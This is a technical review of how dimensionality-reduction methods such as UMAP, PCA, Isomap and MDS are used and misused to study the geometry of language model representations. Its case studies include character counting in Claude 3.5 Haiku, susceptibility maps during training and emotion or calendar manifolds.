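The maps are good evidence against a completely random arrangement, provided that random directions mapped with the same settings look different. That comparison is necessary because UMAP can produce fine structure where none exists, as McInnes and colleagues showed with a solid cube. The maps are weaker evidence against another version of the hypothesis that Apollo Research considers, in which correlations between features determine their positions. That version would predict clusters of related topics. The post's better example is the features for the days of the week, which researchers found, without using UMAP, to lie on a circle in the right order.

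A causal intervention would be needed to show whether the model uses this arrangement. According to the post, a powerful method can find structure in activations that the model can't use. The post also notes that in any space organised by meaning, sentences about blue boats would sit near other sentences about boats and near others about blue things. The clusters could therefore be a by-product of some other organisation.

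A UMAP of feature directions may show little structure if most of the features are almost equally far apart. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained sparse autoencoders on Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers that process gene data. The feature directions were close to perpendicular. In Geneformer, the average absolute cosine similarity between two features was 0.033 to 0.040, depending on the layer, compared with about 0.024 for random directions in the same 1,152 dimensions. Most features were therefore almost equally far apart.

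The features were nevertheless organised in another way. Kendiukhov linked features that were active together more often than chance would predict, using the score

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

If two features are each active 1 per cent of the time and both are active 0.1 per cent of the time, they are active together ten times as often as chance would predict, and the score is 3.3. A clustering algorithm divided the resulting network into 6 to 12 groups per layer, with themes such as cell division and metabolism. Features with nearly perpendicular directions can still be active together, so a feature UMAP with no visible structure wouldn't show that the features are unrelated.

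*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clusters feature directions from GPT-2 and Mistral-7B directly, without a map, then counts the principal components needed to hold 80 per cent of each group's variance. The median ratio of features to components was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B, which the paper takes as a sign of shared low-dimensional structure. This is modest evidence, especially for Mistral-7B, because even a group of equally distant directions would have a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5 with the mean subtracted.

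*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups directions that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. This can be useful for a circle of features, because features on opposite sides point in very different directions but lie in the same plane.

### Susceptibilities: how a model's parts affect a prediction

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses UMAP to follow a small language model through training, an idea taken from biologists who map gene activity in developing embryos. The model has 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) and no MLP.

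Each point on their maps is a token in its context, described by 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one per head. To estimate them, the team makes many small random changes to the model's weights, favouring changes that do little harm to its predictions overall. For a head C, a context x and the token y that follows it, the susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big].$$

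Here $\phi_C$ is the rise in the model's average loss (its prediction error) when only head C changes, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token, and L is the average loss over all tokens. Suppose one change to the head has no effect, while another raises the average loss by 0.2 and the loss on this token by 0.7. The second term is then 0 for the first change and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for the other, so the covariance is 0.025 and the susceptibility is −0.025. A negative susceptibility suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive one suggests that it makes that prediction worse.

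Two tokens are therefore close if the same heads help or hinder their prediction to a similar degree. This is different from having similar activations, because a susceptibility depends on which token comes next, whereas the model's activations at that point depend only on the context.

### What the maps showed during training

Wang and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 260,000 tokens, drawn equally from 13 text collections, including ones of computer code, patents and emails. They mapped these susceptibilities after 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 training steps.

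The map has a long, thin body, which the team calls the "rainbow serpent" because different kinds of token form coloured bands along it. Tokens that most heads help to predict are at one end, and tokens whose prediction most heads hinder are at the other. The bands are largely absent early in training and clear by step 17,500.

The body also thickens between steps 9,000 and 17,500. At about the same time, the model develops an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that predicts repetitions. If "the cat" has appeared earlier in a passage, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". Tokens that complete such repetitions move to one side of the body, and word endings lie along the other.

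The third structure was new to the team. Spaces that follow other spaces form a "spacing fin" that sticks out from the body, and tokens farther out on the fin tend to have more spaces before them. At step 9,000 these tokens formed a separate cluster. By step 17,500 one end of the cluster had joined the body, and by the end of training the other end had too. The team suggests that the model has developed a way to count spaces, but the team can't yet explain how it works.

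### Testing the team's defence of UMAP

Wang and colleagues, citing Chari and Pachter, acknowledge that UMAP doesn't preserve global structure and evens out density. They argue that these limitations don't undermine their findings because the findings concern large-scale patterns that depend on which points are near each other, both on the map and in the original data.

This is a reasonable defence of the coloured bands, which depend on tokens having neighbours of the same kind, but a weaker defence of the shapes. The length and thickness of the body and the size of the fin depend on how UMAP arranges distant groups and how much space it gives them. A pattern isn't more reliable because it is large, since UMAP preserves large-scale arrangement least well. Claims about the shapes need evidence from the 16 original numbers.

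The long body has that support. At the end of training, the first principal component holds 95.2 per cent of the variance and the second 2.6 per cent, so the data are about six times as spread out along the first axis as along the second. The thickening is also supported, because among the tokens that complete repetitions, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent between steps 9,000 and 17,500. These tokens also spread out relative to the others along that component, which draws heavily on the heads of the induction circuit. PCA alone could have revealed this change.

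The fin is harder to assess because it disappears in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens form a dense cluster inside the body. The team infers that the fin depends on later components, which together account for only 1.6 per cent of the variance. UMAP can show this small difference because it compares each token with its 45 nearest neighbours out of 260,000. Those neighbours are almost identical along the main axis, so small differences in other directions help determine which tokens are nearest. But UMAP rescales local distances, so the fin's size on the map is a poor guide to how different its tokens are.

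The average susceptibilities of spaces shift as the number of preceding spaces increases. This supports the order of tokens along the fin without relying on the map, but it doesn't show that the model counts spaces. The same shift could occur if the model became more certain that another space would follow.

The team also redrew the maps using a range of neighbour counts, from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any structure that didn't appear in all of them. This protects against the false detail that UMAP can produce with few neighbours, but not against distortions that occur at every setting.

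They then repeated the analysis on three more models with the same design, trained from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. All three developed the bands and a spacing fin, but in two of them the fin never separated from the body, so the separation is not a necessary stage of development. The bands and the fin don't depend on one training run, but if UMAP consistently distorts this kind of data, it would do so in all four models.

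### The follow-up study

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) relies less on UMAP than the embryology study did. The team, which includes all four researchers from that study, calls the maps "purely illustrative" and bases no claims on them alone. They calculated 780,000 susceptibility vectors for Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and looked for clusters in the original 32-dimensional data.

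Their algorithm links each vector to its 45 nearest neighbours and searches for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's link weight that leads out of the group. It found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk used for multiplication and one used for formatting. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90 per cent of their members. About half of the 510 matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on a larger Pythia model.

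These clusters don't depend on UMAP's layout, so they are much better evidence than islands on a map. They do share one of UMAP's assumptions, however. The weight of a link between x and y is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\sigma_x\sigma_y}\right),$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the distance from x to its 45th neighbour. Making every distance in a region ten times as long leaves these weights unchanged, so conductance, like UMAP, mostly ignores differences in density.

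The team also tested the 510 clusters in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters' conductance was well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups of tokens. Comparing clusters with random groups is a weak test, because some clusters contain only one kind of token, and any model may respond to the same token in similar ways. A stricter test would compare each cluster with other uses of the same token.

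The follow-up extends the method to larger models, but it doesn't settle what the spacing fin is. Pythia's tokenizer can encode up to 24 spaces as a single token, so counting spaces one by one is less useful in these models. No independent group seems to have repeated the embryology study.

### Clustering on UMAP coordinates

Some researchers use UMAP as a step in a calculation and never interpret the picture. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) use UMAP this way to choose maths problems for training a language model by reinforcement learning. The model learns most from problems it solves about half the time, and the team wants to find such problems without neglecting rarer types.

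They sort the problems into a tree:

1. Represent each problem by its average activation in a middle layer of the model.
2. Use PCA to keep 95 per cent of the variance.
3. Stop if the group is already simple, meaning that it is connected and has a low intrinsic dimension.
4. Otherwise, map the group with UMAP and run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions separated by sparser ones.
5. Repeat the process within each cluster.

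McKenzie and colleagues say they use UMAP only to preserve neighbourhoods for clustering, "not as visual evidence of global geometry". They avoid one mistake by drawing no conclusions from the distances between clusters. But HDBSCAN relies on density and gaps, both of which UMAP alters. If UMAP splits a continuous range of problems, HDBSCAN can turn the split into two categories even if nobody looks at the map. The third step offers some protection because it uses the PCA coordinates, but a connected group with a higher intrinsic dimension can still go on to UMAP.

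The best evidence for the tree is a test of how well its clusters explained differences in how much the model could learn from each problem. The team compared the clusters with 1,000 random groupings of the same sizes. The tree's clusters explained more of the differences, even in a training run that hadn't used the tree to choose problems. They contain some useful information, although they explained only a modest share of the differences. The test doesn't show that UMAP helped, because clustering the PCA coordinates directly might have worked as well.

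The team also built trees before and after reinforcement learning, using the same random seeds. For Qwen3-8B, the number of groups in the tree fell from 50 to 48, and the largest number of branches from one group rose from 13 to 17. It is hard to tell whether these changes reflect a real reorganisation of the model's activations without knowing how much the tree varies between seeds.

*Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026) shows how to check for that variation. Before sorting 181,827 search queries into categories, the researchers ran their ten best settings with six random seeds each. They favoured settings whose clusters scored well on average and varied little between seeds. This guards against clusters that depend on the seed, but not against a false split that UMAP makes with every seed.

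## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

One of the best-supported curved shapes in a language model was found using PCA rather than a neighbour embedding. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first released in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. They found that the number of characters in the current line corresponds to a position along a curve in the residual stream. They then changed the activations to see whether this changed where the model broke lines.

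### The line-breaking task

Many training texts, such as emails and court rulings, wrap at a fixed width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to determine whether the next word fits on the line. The model receives only token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths, so it has to count the characters in the line so far, infer the width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the next word.

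In the team's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide. The last line has reached 42 characters, and the next word should be the name of the element with atomic number 13. A space, "aluminum" and a full stop take ten characters, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the word is "tin", which fits, so the model should write it on the same line.

In a larger test, the team stripped the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

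### Finding the curve

The team first tried probes for single quantities but made little progress, partly because they hadn't yet separated the character count from the line width. A dictionary of 10 million features, from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, was more helpful. Ten of its features respond to position in the line. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlap, so two features are usually active at once.

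Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to the place cells of the hippocampus. The features' ranges also widen as the count rises, much as the brain's sense of number becomes less precise for larger numbers. But a place cell is a physical neuron, and a feature is a direction that an algorithm chose. The ten ranges are probably not an artifact of the algorithm, because dictionaries of three sizes gave very similar ones.

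The features' overlapping ranges suggested a continuous curve. To plot it, the team averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, then ran PCA on the 150 resulting averages. The first six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. In the first three, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three, a more complicated twist. When the team rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks.

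Averaging removes most of what the tokens encode besides the count, so the 95 per cent applies only to differences between averages. The count probably accounts for a much smaller share of the variance among individual activations. Individual activations also scatter around the curve, and probes trained to predict the exact count had a typical error of about 5 characters. Averaging requires knowing which variable to average by, so PCA could show this curve only after the character count had been identified from the features.

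### Why one number takes up several dimensions

A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates predicts the character count very well (R² = 0.985). The counts could still lie on a curve such as a helix, whose points advance steadily along its axis.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the bending. The first is that a curve through a few dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about equally long. Spacing 150 counts along a straight line far enough apart to survive noise would require very long vectors for the high counts, and the normalisation steps in each layer would compress those differences in length. Giving every count its own perpendicular axis would take 150 dimensions.

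The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two tokens by multiplying their vectors by learned weights and taking the inner product. If the count i and the width k were each stored along a single axis, the head could only produce a score that grows with their product, with no peak where the two nearly match. On a circle, it can do better. Place count i at (cos ωi, sin ωi) and width k at (cos ωk, sin ωk), and let the weights rotate the counts forward by ε characters. The score is then

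$$\cos\big(\omega(i+\varepsilon-k)\big),$$

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width.

With only two dimensions, this peak is broad. If the circle covers 150 characters in one turn, the score falls only from 1 to 0.81 at 15 characters from the peak. If we add a circle that turns twice as fast and another that turns three times as fast, the average of the three scores at that distance is 0.27. The three circles take up six dimensions. Haiku's curve only approximately has this form, but waves like these explain at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

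### How attention heads estimate the space left

Line-break tokens have a similar curve for line width. In the residual stream, the probe direction for a given count is most similar to the one for the same width, but the cosine similarity reaches only about 0.25. Multiplying the directions by the weights of what the team calls a boundary head brings the highest similarities close to 1 and matches each count to a slightly greater width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

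A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space, because its output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. Haiku uses sets of about three heads, each with a different offset. Each head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, but the sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, on which the different amounts of remaining space are evenly spread.

Near its final layer, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a score based on this boundary ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't about 91 per cent of the time.

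### Interventions on the subspace

The team tested the six-dimensional subspace in two ways. They first deleted the part of each activation at one early layer that lies in the leading components. This greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. For comparison, they deleted random subspaces of the same dimension.

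The other test replaced one count with another. If $\mu_i$ is the average activation for count i, the edited activation is

$$a'=a-\mu_i+\mu_c.$$

The team made this change at the last two tokens of the aluminium prompt, in three neighbouring early layers, with a range of values for the new count c. Changing only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line. Both kinds of test also worked on the two-dimensional subspace for the remaining space.

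They also tried to make the model miscount by changing the text. In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, the string "@@" is a delimiter after which a line count may need to restart. When the team inserted it into the aluminium prompt without changing the length of the line, heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attended to the "@@", which disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly code or delimiters. The more a string drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction. This is good evidence that the heads help to count, but it doesn't test the shape of the curve.

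These steps would not have been possible in UMAP coordinates. Deleting a subspace means subtracting $VV^{\top}a$ from the activation $a$, where the columns of $V$ are the subspace's axes. A UMAP map has no such axes. A head's weights also can't multiply map coordinates, so a UMAP map couldn't be used to check how a head rotates the curve.

A UMAP plot can still suggest which groups of activations to average. Wen and colleagues used one this way in their addition study, but intervened with vectors from the original space. Gurnee and colleagues could likewise have swapped whole average vectors without PCA, but PCA allowed them to show that six dimensions were enough.

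### PCA produces waves from random drift

PCA can also make ordinary data look like an interesting curve. Suppose a path takes three steps, each along a new axis, so that it visits (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). PCA places these four points as follows:

| Point | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| After one step | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| After two steps | −0.35 | −0.35 |
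| After three steps | −0.85 | 0.35 |

The first component follows half a cosine wave and the second follows a full one, so the plot shows an arch. The path only ever moved in new directions, though a reader might take the arch to mean that something in the system fell and then recovered. The waves appear because the squared distance between two points depends only on the number of steps between them, much as it does for De and Chaudhuri's evenly spaced neurons and GPT-2's helix of token positions.

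Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove this for long random walks in many dimensions. At step t of n, the k-th component is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$, and it accounts for $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61 per cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second. A plot of any two components is a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. On a plot of the second and third components, the points one-sixth and five-sixths of the way through the walk coincide, closing a loop, although they are far apart in the full space.

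Neuroscientists have the same problem. Shinn (2023) described "phantom oscillations" in PCA, wave-like components that don't come from any real oscillation. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that dimensionality reduction optimises particular statistics of the data, and these may not agree with the most intuitive explanation.

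The PCA results for Haiku are therefore weak evidence of a special code for counting. By the formula above, the first six components of a random walk hold about 91 per cent of the variance, close to the 95 per cent found in Haiku. If the average activation merely drifted as the count increased, PCA would still show a smooth, twisting curve.

The similarity between counts is better evidence that the ripples are in the model. In Haiku, it falls below zero as two counts move apart and then rises above zero again, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. In a random walk, the similarity between the full vectors, with the mean subtracted, falls steadily with distance and never becomes positive again. Ringing appears when many such vectors are squeezed into a few dimensions. PCA can do this, but the researchers also found ringing among the feature directions and the probe directions, which did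 not come from PCA. This suggests that the model itself packs the counts into few dimensions.

The team reproduced the effect in a simulation without PCA. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing.

### Curves from the statistics of language

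Waves may also reflect real regularities in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive them for word embeddings, simple models that give each word a vector based on how often it appears near other words. The derivation starts from a symmetry. If $P_{ij}$ is how often words i and j appear together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are how often each appears, then

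$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,C(\text{distance between }i\text{ and }j).$$

For months, this means that only the time between two of them determines how often they appear together, compared with chance. The principal components of the word vectors are then waves. Because months form a cycle, the waves come in sine and cosine pairs, and the leading pair forms a circle. Years form an open sequence, so the leading components form an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

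In the data, this dependence on distance is close to an exponential decay, $e^{-\text{distance}/\sigma}$. The variance of a wave with frequency k is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2k^2}.$$

When σk is large, this falls as 1/k², as in a random walk. The two match because a random walk that is constantly pulled back towards a centre also has exponentially decaying similarities. A PCA plot therefore can't show whether a curve comes from an orderly pattern in language or from random drift.

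Karkada and colleagues have evidence besides the plots. They measured the co-occurrence symmetry directly in text, and their predicted curves matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model. When they deleted all the co-occurrences between months, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because other seasonal words, such as "ski", contain enough information to restore the circle. They also prove that a linear probe can recover a word's position in the sequence from a few of these waves, which may help explain why a probe could read Haiku's character count so well.

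They cite Haiku's line-breaking curve as an example of the rippled shapes their theory explains. But their proofs concern words that appear near one another, and a character count isn't a word in the text. Applying the theory to Haiku requires assuming that the similarity of two counts depends only on the difference between them. This is only roughly true, because features for higher counts cover wider ranges.

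### What the interventions establish

Haiku evidently uses the six-dimensional subspace to decide when to break lines. Deleting these directions does most of its damage at line breaks, and putting in the average for another count changes the model's decision. An artefact of PCA wouldn't explain either result. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a subspace found with PCA may also hold unrelated information, but they consider this less of a problem here because the count is active in the subspace at almost every token.

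The interventions don't show that the curve's shape matters, because replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for 30 would work just as well if the 150 averages were scattered at random in the subspace. The boundary heads are better evidence for the shape, since a single rotation can pair each count with a slightly larger line width only if the counts are arranged regularly. But the team inferred this from the weights and didn't test it by changing the rotation.

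A more direct test would compare two edits that both aim for a count of 60. One would use the midpoint of the straight line between the averages for 40 and 80, and the other would use the point for 60 on the curve. If the shape matters, the second edit should make the model act more reliably as if the line of text had 60 characters. For other concepts, such as weekdays and temperature, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving a model's activations from one average to the next changes its outputs smoothly.

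### Training Llama on an ideal helix

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues looked for the same structure in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B (*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, 2026). They averaged the layer 5 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Three principal components explained 96.8 per cent of the variance, and the averages again formed a helix-like curve.

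The helix makes just under one turn, with a fitted period of 155 characters. This is suspicious because the period almost matches the range of counts in the analysis, and PCA also turns random drift into a component with exactly one full wave over the range. Refitting the period on counts from 1 to 100 would show whether it depends on the range. When the team extended the range to 300 characters, the curve didn't make a second turn in the three dimensions they tracked, so "helix" describes only part of the curve.

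Their ablations agree with the results from Haiku. They measured error as the number of characters by which a predicted line break misses the correct width, allowing for the length of the next word. At a width of 150, deleting the three leading components raised the error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while deleting three random directions had no effect.

They then trained the model to have a tidier helix. They defined the helix's three axes with linear probes instead of PCA, and trained a small set of added weights to move the average activation for each count to its ideal position. This training never scored the model's predictions of text. The table compares it with ordinary training on the text and with several other targets, using the average error over widths up to 300:

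| Training target | Error (characters) |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 13.5 |
| Correct next token | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix on the probe axes | 7.3 |
| Count itself, read by one probe | 7.9 |
| Ideal circle, without the third axis | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| Model's own averages, enlarged, on the probe axes | 9.0 |
| Model's own averages, enlarged, on the PCA axes | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix on three random axes | 10.6 |
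| Ideal helix on the PCA axes | 13.2 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, but most of that gain doesn't depend on the helix. Training the model so that one fixed probe would read the correct count from its activations gave about 90 per cent of the improvement, and a helix on random axes gave almost half. A clearer representation of the count seems to matter much more than its exact shape. An ideal helix on the PCA axes, where the team had first seen one, hardly helped, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the helix account.

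Todd and colleagues also copied the trained model's helix coordinates into the original model, which lowered the error only from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying 1,024 directions at the same layer lowered it to 9.3. Training on the helix must therefore have improved other parts of the activation, and the team acknowledges that the benefit extends beyond the representation they targeted. Deleting the three probe axes from the original model had little effect at widths up to 150, so the original model doesn't depend much on the axes the team trained at those widths.

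Shape mattered more in the team's other task, which asked questions such as "Which month comes four months after June?" Training the model to place the numbers in the question on ideal circles raised its accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, while training it to place them at evenly spaced points on a line raised it to 60.5 per cent. Circles suit this task because the model adds numbers using representations that repeat at intervals such as 2, 5 and 10, whereas a character count only increases until the line ends.

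## Emotions, weekdays and ages: distances along curved representations

The experiments on Haiku didn't test whether distance along the character-count curve affects what the model does. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure distances in the activations without relying on a two-dimensional picture.

### Isomap and MDS on emotions

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, ran the study most similar to the seven-method comparison of brain recordings. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments, choosing from 28 labels. Gemma agreed with human raters only 19.4 per cent of the time, and Mistral only 13.7 per cent. They kept the activations from correct answers, averaged them over the tokens of each prompt, and used only emotions with at least 100 examples, which left 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for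 Mistral.

Choi and Weber trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of each pair of emotions, and used its accuracy on held-out examples as the distance between the two emotions for both Isomap and MDS. Two emotions that the classifier often confuses are therefore close.

The two-dimensional MDS maps resemble a V, with neutral near the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Some psychologists draw emotions the same way, plotting pleasantness against arousal, because strong feelings of either kind tend to be more arousing. The team rotated and scaled each layer's map to fit human ratings of the emotion words, then repeated the fit 2,000 times with shuffled labels. The match was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. With UMAP instead of MDS, it was significant in 41 of Gemma's layers and 10 of Mistral's. In the larger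 LLaMA-3-70B, both methods matched the ratings in 34 of 80 layers. Neither method had a consistent advantage across the three models.

Isomap and MDS also performed similarly in two or more dimensions, where their trustworthiness generally differed by less than 0.03. In two dimensions, Isomap was slightly worse on average for both models. In one dimension, Isomap's median gain over MDS was 0.161 for Gemma and 0.127 for Mistral. Choi and Weber suggest that Isomap unrolls the V into a line. The comparison slightly favours Isomap, because they chose its number of neighbours to maximise trustworthiness and MDS has no such setting.

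The team then divided geodesic distances, measured through links between neighbouring emotions, by straight-line distances. The 10th and 90th percentiles of this ratio were 1.00 and 1.80 in Gemma, and 0.80 and 1.42 in Mistral. Choi and Weber conclude that the emotion spaces are "almost Euclidean", with curvature too modest to make straight-line distances useless.

These ratios are weak evidence for or against curvature. A perfect ring is curved, and its ratios at the same percentiles are 1.00 and 1.43. But flat data can also produce high ratios. Gemma's classifiers averaged over 90 per cent accuracy in every layer, so many of the distances must lie between 0.9 and 1. Two emotions with no direct link are at least two hops apart, and two hops of 0.9 add up to 1.8 even without curvature. Mistral has ratios below 1, which exact distances can't produce because no path is shorter than a straight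 line.

High accuracies also make the emotions nearly equidistant. Gemma's effective number of dimensions (D, defined earlier) was about 17, while 20 perfectly equidistant points would have 19. Many of these apparent dimensions could come from using accuracy as a distance.

The V could partly come from the same choice, because accuracy can't exceed 1. Suppose that an unpleasant emotion, neutral and a pleasant emotion lie on a straight line in the activations. A classifier might separate each emotion from neutral with 95 per cent accuracy and the two extremes with 100 per cent. Given distances of 0.95, 0.95 and 1, MDS draws a V with an angle of about 64 degrees at neutral. Isomap could add the two shorter distances and straighten the V. Its advantage in one dimension may therefore come from correcting the distance measure rather than from unrolling a curve in the activations.

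Choi and Weber repeated the MDS analysis with cosine distances between average activations, which don't have this ceiling, and again found agreement with the human ratings. This supports the claim that the models organise emotions somewhat as people do, but it is weaker evidence about Isomap because the check used MDS. The near-tie in trustworthiness suggests that a nonlinear method adds little here, as in the simpler brain recordings, but the comparison used at most 20 points per layer.

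Another of the team's results doesn't depend on a map. When a model chose the wrong emotion, its activation tended to lie closer to the boundary between the right and wrong emotions than when it chose the right one. A second classifier used these distances from all layers to judge whether Gemma's answer was right. It was 77.6 per cent accurate, compared with 69.4 per cent for always guessing that the answer was wrong.

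### From cosine similarity to distance along a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains why distances along a curve might correspond to distances between a concept's values. The paper treats a concept as a set of values with a distance between each pair. For dates, this could be the number of days between them, counted the shorter way round the year. Each value z has a direction in activation space, given by a unit vector φ(z).

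Their main hypothesis is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them:

$$\varphi(z)\cdot\varphi(z')=g(d^2),\qquad g(0)=1,\quad g'(0)<0.$$

The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a short step, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², so

$$\|\varphi(z)-\varphi(z')\|^2=2-2g(d^2)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

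A short step of length $d$ between concept values therefore becomes a step of length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ between activations. The multiplier is the same everywhere on the curve, so adding up many short steps gives a path whose length is the distance travelled in concept values times that constant. Modell and colleagues prove this for any path of finite length.

The hypothesis doesn't cover values that are far apart, which is useful because their straight-line distances can be misleading. For example, on the curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)/√2, whose vectors have length one, the straight-line distance is 1.73 between points a quarter-turn apart but only 1.41 between points half a turn apart. The distance along the curve correctly doubles, from 2.48 to 4.97.

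Modell and colleagues tested the idea on colours, dates and years. For colours and dates, they used an OpenAI model that turns text into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and kept the first few principal components. For the years 1900 to 1999, they passed activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 through a sparse autoencoder to isolate the features for years. They estimated path lengths with the first two steps of Isomap, as Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley did in their test of the grid-cell torus.

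For dates, path length had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days around the calendar. Colours fitted a circle of hues only weakly. The years appeared along the curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were farther apart. When the team replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation with path length rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

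A logarithmic scale is plausible, but the team adopted it after the ordinary scale had failed. Any smooth curve that doesn't cross itself will fit perfectly if researchers can choose the spacing of the values, because they can define distance as length along the curve. The hypothesis is therefore testable only if the distances are fixed in advance. Repeating the test on a model released later would show whether the scale shifts with the release date.

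Like Isomap, the method is vulnerable to shortcuts. Modell and colleagues say that a researcher often has to remove false links by hand. They also found clear structure in the principal components they discarded, so the distances describe only part of how the model represents a date or a colour.

### Steering along a curve and across it

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared moving an activation along a curve with moving it in a straight line. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with similar questions about months, letters and ages, and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They then built a curve for each task:

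1. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components and average all those with the same correct answer.
2. Fit a smooth curve that passes exactly through the averages, closing it for weekdays and months and leaving it open for letters and ages.
3. To measure the geodesic distance between two answers, cut the curve between them into 150 short pieces and add up the lengths.

The team also built a curve from the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The team measured the difference between two outputs p and q by the Hellinger distance,

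$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big)^2},$$

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no overlap. They call the two curves the activation manifold and the behaviour manifold. The isometry score is the correlation between distances along the two, and it is 1 if the distances are in perfect proportion.

For the steering test, the team moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the model's output at each step. They then measured how far the outputs strayed in total from the behaviour manifold. Lower straying values in the table mean the outputs stayed closer to ones the model produces naturally.

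| Task | Isometry score, along curve | Same score, straight line | Straying, along curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The scores of 0.999 are weak evidence that the ages are arranged in order in activation space. If the averages for the 91 ages were scattered there at random, a curve joining them in order of age would have steps of similar length, so distance along it would still grow steadily with the difference in age. If neighbouring ages also gave similarly spaced outputs, the isometry score would be close to 1. The straight-line score is more informative because it doesn't depend on the order in which the team joined the points. Random scatter would give a straight-line score near 0, so 0.36 shows that the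 ages have some order in the activations, but much less than 0.999 suggests.

The team also reports a correlation of 0.99 for a small model that predicts video frames. But they calculated that model's "behaviour" from distances between activations, so a close match was almost guaranteed.

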